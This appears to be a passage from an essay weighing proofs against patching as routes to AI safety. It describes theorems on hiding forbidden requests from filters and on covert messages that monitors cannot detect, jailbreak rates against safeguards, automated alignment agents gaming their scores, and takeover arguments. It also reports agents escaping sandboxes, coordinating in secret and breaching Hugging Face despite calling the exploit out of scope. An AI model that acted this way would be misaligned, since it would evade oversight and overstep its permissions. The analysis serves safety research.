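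This is far more manageable than simulating 36 trillion cells, and it is deliberately cautious, since it would rule out some helpful gene therapies. However, each of the 50,000 checks needs a trustworthy limit on how two proteins can interact, and Ammann admits that the wider screening system is too hard for current technology. Some viruses also use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time could miss them, and toxins can kill people without any virus.

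"Never help to make a pathogen" is even harder to specify. It covers advice as well as printing, so whether an action breaks it depends on what the person asking already knows and intends to do, and on biology that nobody has discovered yet. In Großmann's example of the drug company, help with protein binding became dangerous only when a new pathogen appeared, which nobody could have named in a specification beforehand.

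Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are therefore right about the broad rule, at least for now, but the narrow rules are worth having. If a synthesiser provably obeyed its list, an AI agent that took over the laboratory's computers still couldn't use it to print smallpox.

### Choosing a target, knowing it and keeping up with it

Better biology would not settle what people want from AI. Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying alignment into three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people actually want and what effects actions will have, and dealing with a target that changes. Patching faces these problems too, though not equally.

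Choosing a target is difficult even for something as narrow as removing bias. Großmann cites researchers who removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a mathematical representation of words, but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which association was a harmful stereotype. Großmann points out that handing such decisions to a fair process would require people to define a fair process.

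Developers who patch face the same problem whenever a tester marks an answer as a failure. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to check models against OpenAI's written rules, including one against advice that could cause immediate physical harm if followed badly. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which can save someone whose heart has stopped. A developer who changed those answers to satisfy the judges would have made the model more dangerous.

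Patching has an advantage over proof when safe behaviour is hard to define, because people can often recognise a failure that they couldn't have described in advance. The owners of the company's servers can see that the overnight agent shouldn't have deleted their logs, even if they have no general definition of good behaviour. They only need to judge that one case to patch the agent, whereas proving it safe would require a standard for every case before it started work.

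Some failures are still hard to recognise. Großmann imagines a model that is forbidden to attack software and is asked to write a secure chat program. The model finds an unknown flaw in a popular code library and works around it, but the odd workaround may reveal the flaw to an expert. A tester who doesn't know about the flaw would see only careful programming.

Patching suits a changing target best, because developers who patch already expect to revise their work. But they may mistake a change in people's standards for an improvement in the model. If complaints about an agent acting without asking fall from 100 a week to 20, the developer may have fixed the behaviour, or users may have got used to it.

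Not every failure comes from a poor specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates specification failures from failures to learn the intended behaviour or to carry it out reliably. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", according to an investigation that Großmann quotes. It still favoured continuing, on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A clearer definition of the task would probably not have helped, since the agent had already identified the exploit as out of scope.

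### What people can state exactly now

| Property | Can people state it exactly? | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can't tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains | Yes | A scheme that meets the definition |
| The overnight agent never changes a file in the log directory | Yes | A correct account of the operating system and hardware |
| A synthesiser prints only approved sequences | Yes | Good judgement about what to approve |
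| A car never hits the van in front | Yes, for stated limits on braking | Limits that hold on real roads |
| A virus can't enter human cells | Partly | Reliable limits on how proteins interact |
| A chatbot never manipulates its users | No | An agreed line between persuasion and manipulation, and a model of human psychology |
| An agent always acts as its developers and users intend | No | A way to settle what they intend in situations they haven't considered |

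The exact properties mostly concern things a program can inspect or an instrument can measure, such as files, sequences and distances. Listing more of these properties will not capture what the last row describes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) cites a proof that, for tasks too open-ended for any finite description, no finite list of forbidden behaviours can match what people intend.

An incomplete specification can still be good enough, because the danger of an omission depends on what the system can do. A rule that protects only the logs leaves out passwords, but this doesn't matter if the agent can't change them. Developers can therefore limit an agent's powers until they know how to write exact rules against every harm it could still do. This works well for a synthesiser but badly for a general assistant, which people value mainly because they can ask it for things nobody planned for.

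## What can be proved about AI systems, and what has been

Even when people can state a property exactly, they may not be able to prove it. Several recent papers argue that proofs of AI safety, or the filters meant to enforce it, must fall short. Most of the mathematics is sound, but it often supports a narrower conclusion than the papers draw.

### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev told NIST that the guardrail theorem means there "will always be some prompt" that could defeat any defence, but the theorem is about the lengths of computer programs.

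A very short program can print a million a's. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program a string's Kolmogorov complexity. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin used this idea to give a new form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Vassilev applies Chaitin's argument to prompts:

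1. A company's policy blocks some set of prompts. The set is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless remark about the weather.
2. Choose a number n, say a million. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each prints at most one prompt. So infinitely many blocked prompts have no program that short. If x is one of them, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than a million bits" is true.
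3. Suppose a proof checker accepted a proof of a statement like this. Somebody could then write a search program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof, starting with the shortest, until the checker accepts one. It then prints the prompt in question.
4. The search program is short. It has to contain the number n, which takes 20 bits, but the rest is the same for every n. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, the program has 10,020 bits and prints x. But the checker has just accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer can print x.

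This is a contradiction, so a checker that accepts only true statements can never accept a proof of the statement about x, even though that statement is true.

So far the argument works, but Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", which doesn't follow. The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that prints x, not about whether the filter lets x through, and Vassilev chose x from the prompts that the policy already blocks. The paper's example of a truth to be checked is that x is an adversarial prompt, but the proof uses the statement about program length.

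If a filter blocks every prompt, the set of blocked prompts is infinite and all four steps work as before. There are still true statements about program length that no checker can confirm, yet no prompt gets past the filter. The four steps also apply to a bank's chatbot that accepts only ten approved questions. Such a chatbot has limited use, but no other question can jailbreak it.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This version has the same gap, and in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false because short programs can print all the blocked prompts. Vassilev counts this case as a success because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but the theorem was supposed to produce a true statement that the checker doesn't accept.

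*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. In its abstract, Vassilev claims the same limits and refers readers to the preprint, but mentions no further argument that would connect program length to evasion.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and has a similar problem. Hasan proves that for large enough n, no checker can confirm the combined statement "this output complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n". Hasan infers that some compliant outputs can never be certified. But the combined statement may be unprovable only because of its second half. If the policy bans the word "password", a program can read a million random characters and confirm that they comply. The record of that check is a proof of compliance, although nobody can prove how complex the characters are.

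The case for patching doesn't depend on these theorems. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time. This is better evidence that current guardrails need constant repair, but it doesn't show that every possible guardrail will fail.

### A filter that is weaker than its model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem directly about evasion. One of them is Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure signatures in the 1980s. Their definition requires a filter to accept nearly all the prompts an innocent user would send, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They also assume the filter runs much faster than the model. Developers usually want this, since a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and might need a filter of its own.

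The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve, but only slowly. One kind relies on squaring modulo n, as Rabin's scheme does. Suppose n is 77 and we start with 2 and square ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. We get 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With a large n, someone who doesn't know its factors apparently has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

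The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a billion squarings, the maker gets the answer almost immediately, while everyone else has to wait for the squarings to finish.

In the construction by Ball and colleagues, an attacker locks a forbidden request inside such a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The model runs for long enough to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. A filter that could tell these prompts from ordinary ones could be used to break the puzzle faster than is assumed possible. This is a security reduction in which the defender has to solve the hard problem that the attacker relies on.

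The theorem shows only that some models can't be protected by a fast filter. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden puzzles and obey the contents, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they point out that weaknesses that look contrived have caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

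Developers also have options that the theorem doesn't cover. A filter could use as much computation as the model or examine the model's internal workings. It could also check the answer, since a bomb recipe is recognisable even if the request for it was hidden. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about filters on answers, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it applies when harm is hard to recognise. A realistic example of such harm would be a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. In the theorem, however, they construct the definition of harm along with the model.

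The results are most worrying for a company that uses a cheap monitor to watch a powerful agent. Ball and colleagues prove that no filter with realistic computing power can detect hidden messages between an agent and an attacker who share a secret key, assuming that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. Two copies of a misaligned model might not need to agree on a key, because they already have the same weights.

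These theorems depend on cryptographic assumptions, as security proofs do. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on squaring, although newer puzzles use lattice problems that may resist one. If AI models find fast solutions to those problems too, this obstacle to filtering will disappear, and much of cryptography will no longer be secure.

### How hard it is to check a network

Other results concern how hard verification is. Many neural networks use units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). If you know which units are on, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, and a computer can quickly find the worst input. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can skip most of them by showing that many units never switch for the inputs in question, but no known method is fast for every network.

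Großmann collects several theorems of this kind.

| What people want to check | How hard it is in the worst case | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| A simple property of a network with on-off units | NP-complete | A counterexample is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly |
| A rule about how a system behaves over time | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as the problem above, and probably harder |
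| A simple property of some idealised transformers | EXPSPACE-complete | The memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the description |
| Any non-trivial property of a system that can run arbitrary programs | Undecidable | No method gives the right answer for every system |

As an example of the last row, suppose the overnight agent is told to run a customer's program and delete the logs when the program finishes. The agent will delete the logs only if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no method can always predict whether such an agent will delete the logs.

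The company doesn't have to predict whether the agent will delete logs, though, if a verified operating system prevents it from doing so. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but an engineer can design a particular system to be easy to prove safe. Engineers verified seL4 even though verifying programs in general is undecidable. Großmann agrees that these worst-case theorems don't rule out proofs about restricted systems, but doubts that anyone can certify alignment in open-ended use.

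A machine that runs only programs with a safety proof will refuse some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept this for powerful AI. A company that sells a general assistant may find it harder to accept, because customers will notice the refusals.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws much stronger conclusions from such results. Yao argues that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete, even if some error is acceptable. A single bad input shows that a policy is unsafe, but showing that it is safe may require checking every input, and nobody knows a short certificate that always works. The result assumes that the system is flexible enough to behave in almost any way on a large set of inputs, and that safety means avoiding catastrophe on all of them.

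Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", which means that a randomly chosen policy has no chance of being safe. This doesn't rule out constructing a safe policy deliberately, just as a number chosen at random between 0 and 10 has no chance of being exactly 3, but 3 is easy to choose on purpose. Yao then claims that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility. The car following a van is a counterexample, at least under the assumptions about braking, because whatever its neural network proposes must satisfy a formula that a regulator can check.

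### Image classifiers that provably resist small changes

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks themselves. The most developed work concerns image classifiers, which can mistake a cat for a dog when somebody changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Testers measure resistance to such changes by attacking the classifier and counting the images it still gets right. A certificate instead proves that no change up to a given size will alter the classifier's answer.

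The difference matters because new attacks often defeat defences that did well in tests. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that had survived their designers' own attacks and been accepted at a leading conference. They completely defeated six and partly defeated a seventh.

Certified accuracy under attack is much lower than tested accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that got about 74% of the pictures right under a standard set of attacks. The same year, Altstidl and colleagues reported a certified figure of about 42% for a different network. Better attacks could reduce the 74%, but no attack within the 8-step limit can bring the certified network below 42% on those test pictures.

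Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the best-known form of randomised smoothing, a method that works on larger networks, in 2019. To classify a photograph, a computer makes many copies, adds different random noise to each and asks the network to label them all. The label with the most votes wins. If σ is the strength of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

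R = σ × z(p)

can alter the result. Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve at which a share p of the curve lies below.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 84% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". Then z is about 1, so R is about 0.5. An attacker who alters the photograph shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, a shift of one standard deviation reduces the share labeled "cat" from 84% to 50%, below which "cat" could lose. Any smaller change leaves "cat" with a majority. If 99% of the copies got the label "cat", R would be about 1.16.

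This proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so it can cover networks too large to analyse directly. It does require an estimate of p, which Cohen and colleagues made from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of up to 0.5. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an existing image model to remove the noise before classification.

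A change of 0.5 is tiny. The figure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value moves by about a third of one step out of 255. The guarantee doesn't cover turning the photograph upside down or putting a sticker on the object photographed.

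The same is hard to do for chatbots, because small changes to a sentence can reverse its meaning and an attacker isn't limited to small changes. For chatbots that deal with a single subject, researchers have proved a different kind of limit. They train a small model only on that subject, and the chatbot may give an answer only if the small model doesn't assign it too low a probability. Suppose the small model gives a particular bomb recipe a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the rule lets the chatbot exceed the small model's probability by a factor of at most 10⁵⁰. The chatbot will then produce that recipe with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁵⁰, whatever the prompt. This method could suit a chatbot that gives tax advice, but not a general assistant, which has to cover many subjects.

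### Updates that provably keep what worked

Patches can damage behaviour that used to be good. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (*Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025) note that further training can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when the developers mean no harm. They calculate how far each weight can move before the model's performance on an earlier task might fall below a chosen level. Developers can then train the model however they like, as long as they return any weight that leaves its permitted range to the edge of that range.

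Suppose a program that detects hateful comments gives each comment a score of 2a − b, where a and b are two measurements of the text, and flags the comment if the score is positive. A hateful comment with a = 3 and b = 2 scores 4. If updates can change the weight on a from 2 to anything between 1.5 and 2.5, and the weight on b from −1 to anything between −1.5 and −0.5, the lowest possible score for this comment is 1.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 1.5, so the program will still flag it after any update within those ranges.

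The developers then retrain the program on a different kind of abuse, and the weights become 0.5 and −1.2. The old comment now scores −0.9, so the program misses it. Moving the first weight back to 1.5 raises the score to 2.1, and the program catches the comment again. The same calculation on many comments gives a minimum accuracy for every update within the ranges. A statistical bound extends this guarantee from the sample to new comments of the same kind.

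Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this with text representations produced by several companies' language models. They trained a classifier on one collection of online comments and then updated it on five others. They could guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the first collection, sometimes without losing accuracy on the new one. But they froze the language models and updated only one layer on top of them. They also updated only the final layer in their CIFAR-10 tests, while their tests on handwritten digits used a small three-layer network.

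The method gets weaker in deeper networks because each layer increases the uncertainty from the one before. If the range of possible values tripled at every layer, it would be 9 times as wide after two layers and about 3.5 billion times as wide after twenty. To keep the guarantee, the method may have to leave the early layers almost unchanged, and the model can then learn very little.

This is still a promising idea for developers who rely on patching. A patch could come with a proof that it hasn't undone a particular earlier repair, so they wouldn't have to repeat every test. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy on data like the original sample, and an attacker will look for cases the classifier still gets wrong. It also holds only if people follow the procedure, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore the permitted ranges.

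### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work on seL4 at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is less than the other estimate of 27 person-years, but still more than most companies could have afforded.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that language models would change this, because the proof checker makes their mistakes harmless. In September 2026 Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians had started a project in 2024 to formalize the proof by hand and expected it to take years.

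The following month, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. Claude turned these tests into theorems stating that the code can't crash on any input of a given size, rather than just that it didn't crash on the inputs tried.

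EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points and any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a check written into the code, such as that a length is never negative.) The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

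The theorems apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the entry points never use, or versions compiled for the Intel and ARM chips in most computers and phones. They also don't prove that the library does its job, since an image library that turned every photograph black would satisfy them if it never crashed.

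The proof of seL4 is much stronger in this respect, because it shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. The 20 person-years of work on seL4 and Claude's work therefore established different kinds of properties. Claude can prove some stronger properties too. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard for the format.

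Claude's proofs are long. Smith (2026) reports a total of 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read every line, but people do need to read the 239 theorems and decide whether the model of the processor is right.

The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. This is good evidence that proofs find mistakes that extensive testing misses.

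### Bugs that survive verification

Verified software can still have bugs. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems that other researchers had formally verified. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disks. Others were in the specifications or in the tools that checked the proofs. They found no mistakes in the verified protocols.

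Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, show a similar pattern. In 2011 Yang and colleagues reported that random test programs had revealed more than 325 bugs in compilers for C. They found a few in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but these were in parts the proof didn't cover. After six years of computing time, they had found no program that the verified part translated wrongly.

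In both studies the proofs held and the bugs were elsewhere. Claude's work on compiled code removes one of these gaps, because a compiler bug would show up in the instructions that Claude has to prove safe. The proofs still depend on the models of the processor and Linux. The theorem about crashes would remain true even if a real chip leaked secrets through its timing, as in the Spectre attack on seL4.

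### What cheaper proofs can reach

These advances are immediately useful to the company with the overnight agent. The agent runs inside ordinary software, such as file systems, network tools and the program that enforces its permissions. The fewer bugs this software has, the fewer ways out the agent will find if it looks. Claude can now prove properties of this software with a small fraction of the human labour that seL4 required.

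Nobody has done anything comparable for the agent's aims. The strongest guarantees about neural networks concern small changes to pictures, answers outside a single subject, or average accuracy after an update to the last layer. None of them would show whether the agent wants to delete the company's logs. Given its mathematical results in 2026, AI may well find much better ways to analyse large networks, but it would still need a statement to prove. Claude could turn 239 fuzz tests into theorems because programmers had already written the tests. Nobody has written a test for whether an agent wants what its owners want.

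As proofs become easier to produce, developers' guarantees about the systems around a model are expanding much faster than their guarantees about its aims. This helps a lot when the feared harm requires breaking out of an environment or exceeding a permission. It helps much less when an agent can do harm through work it is permitted to do, such as writing a misleading report for its owners.

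## Whether repeated patching reduces risk fast enough

Developers can't yet prove much about a model's aims, so they have to find and fix the failures those aims cause. Whether this is good enough depends on how fast the remaining risk falls.

Suppose every cycle of release, failure and repair carries a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. Over fifty cycles, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. But if each repair halves the risk in the next cycle, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total stays below 2% no matter how many cycles there are.

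| Invented case | Risk in the first cycle | Risk in the fiftieth cycle | Chance of disaster within fifty cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs make no difference to the risk | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Each repair removes 5% of the remaining risk | 1% | 0.08% | 17% |
| Each repair halves the remaining risk | 1% | Almost zero | 2% |
| Each repair halves the risk, but each new model adds half a percentage point | 1% | 1% | 39% |

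In the last case, the developers do excellent repair work but risk does not fall, because each new model brings back as much risk as they just removed. The disagreement about patching is mostly about which of these cases AI resembles.

Nobody can directly measure a 1% risk of catastrophe, so researchers can only count smaller failures, such as jailbreaks and dishonest answers, and check whether patches make them rarer.

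### Defences that failed a harder test

Developers may think they have reduced a risk when they have only improved a test score. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but in the retests, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

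Some of the defences added warnings to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks, while others used separate filters or hidden signals meant to reveal tampering. The designers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that had little computing time. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence, using programs that learned from failed attempts and an online competition with more than 500 participants.

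Fixed attacks got past one specially trained model 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks got past it 96% of the time. The most resistant of four filters failed against 71% of attacks. In a smaller comparison, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

A developer who relied on the fixed attacks would have thought the specially trained model was nearly safe from this kind of attack. Using the figure from those attacks in the calculation about fifty cycles would give a very reassuring but wrong answer.

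However, Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how expensive it would be to defeat. The retests therefore leave open whether better defences can make attacks too expensive, as Vassilev hopes. The study also provides little evidence about what repeated repair achieves, because no one repaired the 12 defences and attacked them again.

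### Four versions of one safeguard

Anthropic has published that kind of evidence for its classifiers, programs that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions. The original checked prompts and answers separately. After testers found ways around it, Anthropic built a second version that checks each answer together with its prompt. The third reduces computation by screening everything with a small classifier and sending suspicious cases to a larger one. The newest screens with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity.

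Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one method worked on more than five of them.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% |
| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% |
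| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters over three upgrades, or about 35% per upgrade on average. If a 1% risk of disaster fell at that pace with each upgrade, the total risk across all versions would stay below 3%. The newest version also takes far less compute to run than the original, and it refuses only 0.05% of ordinary requests. Part of the improvement came from combining the probe with a classifier, because the two share fewer mistakes than a pair of classifiers does.

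These counts are small, though. If the newest version had been no better than the original, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three later versions together had eight such weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate, which is stronger evidence of progress. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments to testers over the same period, so the comparison isn't exact.

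It is less clear that attacks now take more effort. Four jailbreaks got the original version to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one worked on all eight against the version that reads prompt and answer together, and it took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the newest version without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight, but they found its one serious weakness after 30 hours. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found broadly effective jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

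At five weaknesses per million attempts, an attacker needs about 200,000 attempts to find one. That would exhaust most people, but it may not deter someone with a large team of AI agents. If attackers make four times as many attempts, they will find as many weaknesses as they did before the improvement.

I think this is the best evidence that patching can converge. However, the same team kept improving one design, in a narrow subject where experts can say fairly well what a model must not explain, and neither condition holds for alignment in general.

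### AI agents that repair models

Repairs could also keep up better if AI did more of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried, but it couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

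The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. If a model told the truth 60% of the time and training raised this to 80%, the method had closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved results on all of them. This discouraged the agents from doing well on one test at the expense of the others.

For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times larger, and most still worked in longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

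Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is still useful, because a company that needs repairs can also use the best of 150 attempts.

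The repairs were far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The repaired model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training.

Agents can work this way only on failures that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no tests, and that some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. An agent can try hundreds of repairs if each takes half an hour, but far fewer if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, which would make new models more likely to bring back the risk that repairs remove.

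Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting a method in case it scored higher by chance. More generally, training a model against a detector can hide a fault instead of removing it.

Somebody also has to decide which failures to study and which ideas to try, and AI is much worse at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give about 50%, and the paper estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and nearly all the other models were hard to distinguish from guessing.

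Researchers find these judgements difficult too. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and kept only pairs with confident ratings and a clear difference in score.

Patching depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-run alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Developers know they have a problem when research fails to find a solution, but a convincing, mistaken solution may lead them to release the next model with more confidence than before.

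### More reports than repairs

Finding more flaws reduces risk only if people can fix them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools report 5,000 flaws in widely used software in a year, and its maintainers have time to fix only 200.

How bad this is depends on which flaws the maintainers fix first. If attackers would eventually exploit 1% of the 5,000 flaws, or 50, maintainers who fixed 200 at random would remove about two of those 50. If they could tell which flaws attackers would use, they could fix all 50 and have time left over. Ranking flaws better could therefore help more than finding more of them.

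AI can write fixes too. Michael Dalton of OpenAI recommended using it for this at a security conference in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But maintainers still have to check that a fix doesn't break anything, and users have to install it.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix, but the fix may not last as long as one in ordinary software. A software fix usually stays in place when the next version comes out, because programmers build on the same code. A developer that trains a new model may have to redo the fix and test it again.

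### Failures that allow no repair

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that people won't get the chance to fix the failure that matters most. If a weak AI system turns against its developers, they can switch it off, study what went wrong and try again. They can't do this with a system that can stop them, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Developers must therefore succeed the first time they run such a system, using methods they have tried only on weaker ones.

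On this view, good behaviour from weaker systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave, because a weak system has no real opportunity to take over. It may behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or because an attempt to take over would fail. Developers could tell which only when the system had a chance of succeeding.

In a statement that Großmann quotes and criticises, MIRI concludes that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, the earlier repairs that cut the rate of jailbreaks by three-quarters don't help much. The calculation about fifty cycles would also be misleading, because most of the risk would fall in the one cycle when AI first became capable enough to win against humans.

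The main reply is that capability grows in steps, so weaker systems will reveal many of the faults while people can still repair them. OpenAI's policy of gradual release depends on this. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, similarly says that the industry has learned to observe and work on the failures of present systems. But it argues that developers need better alignment methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

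Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous fault has an independent 60% chance of appearing in each of five generations of weaker models. The chance that it stays hidden in all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the fault appears only in a model that can overpower its developers, all five generations will look safe. Repeated patching therefore works much better for faults that weaker models can show, such as carelessness or cheating on tests, than for a model that would turn on its developers only if it expected to succeed.

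A loss can be permanent without being an extinction. An organisation can survive the decryption of its stored messages and learn from it, but the people whose secrets leaked can't make them secret again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had a chance to learn from a serious failure that it survived when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer. Most agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software.

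OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, during training, agents began leaving messages for one another in the shared service and found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later dealt with the problem didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. OpenAI closed a route they had been exploiting, and its repairs also wiped the messages. Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem by 6 July. Two days later, agents had a new message board that worked differently.

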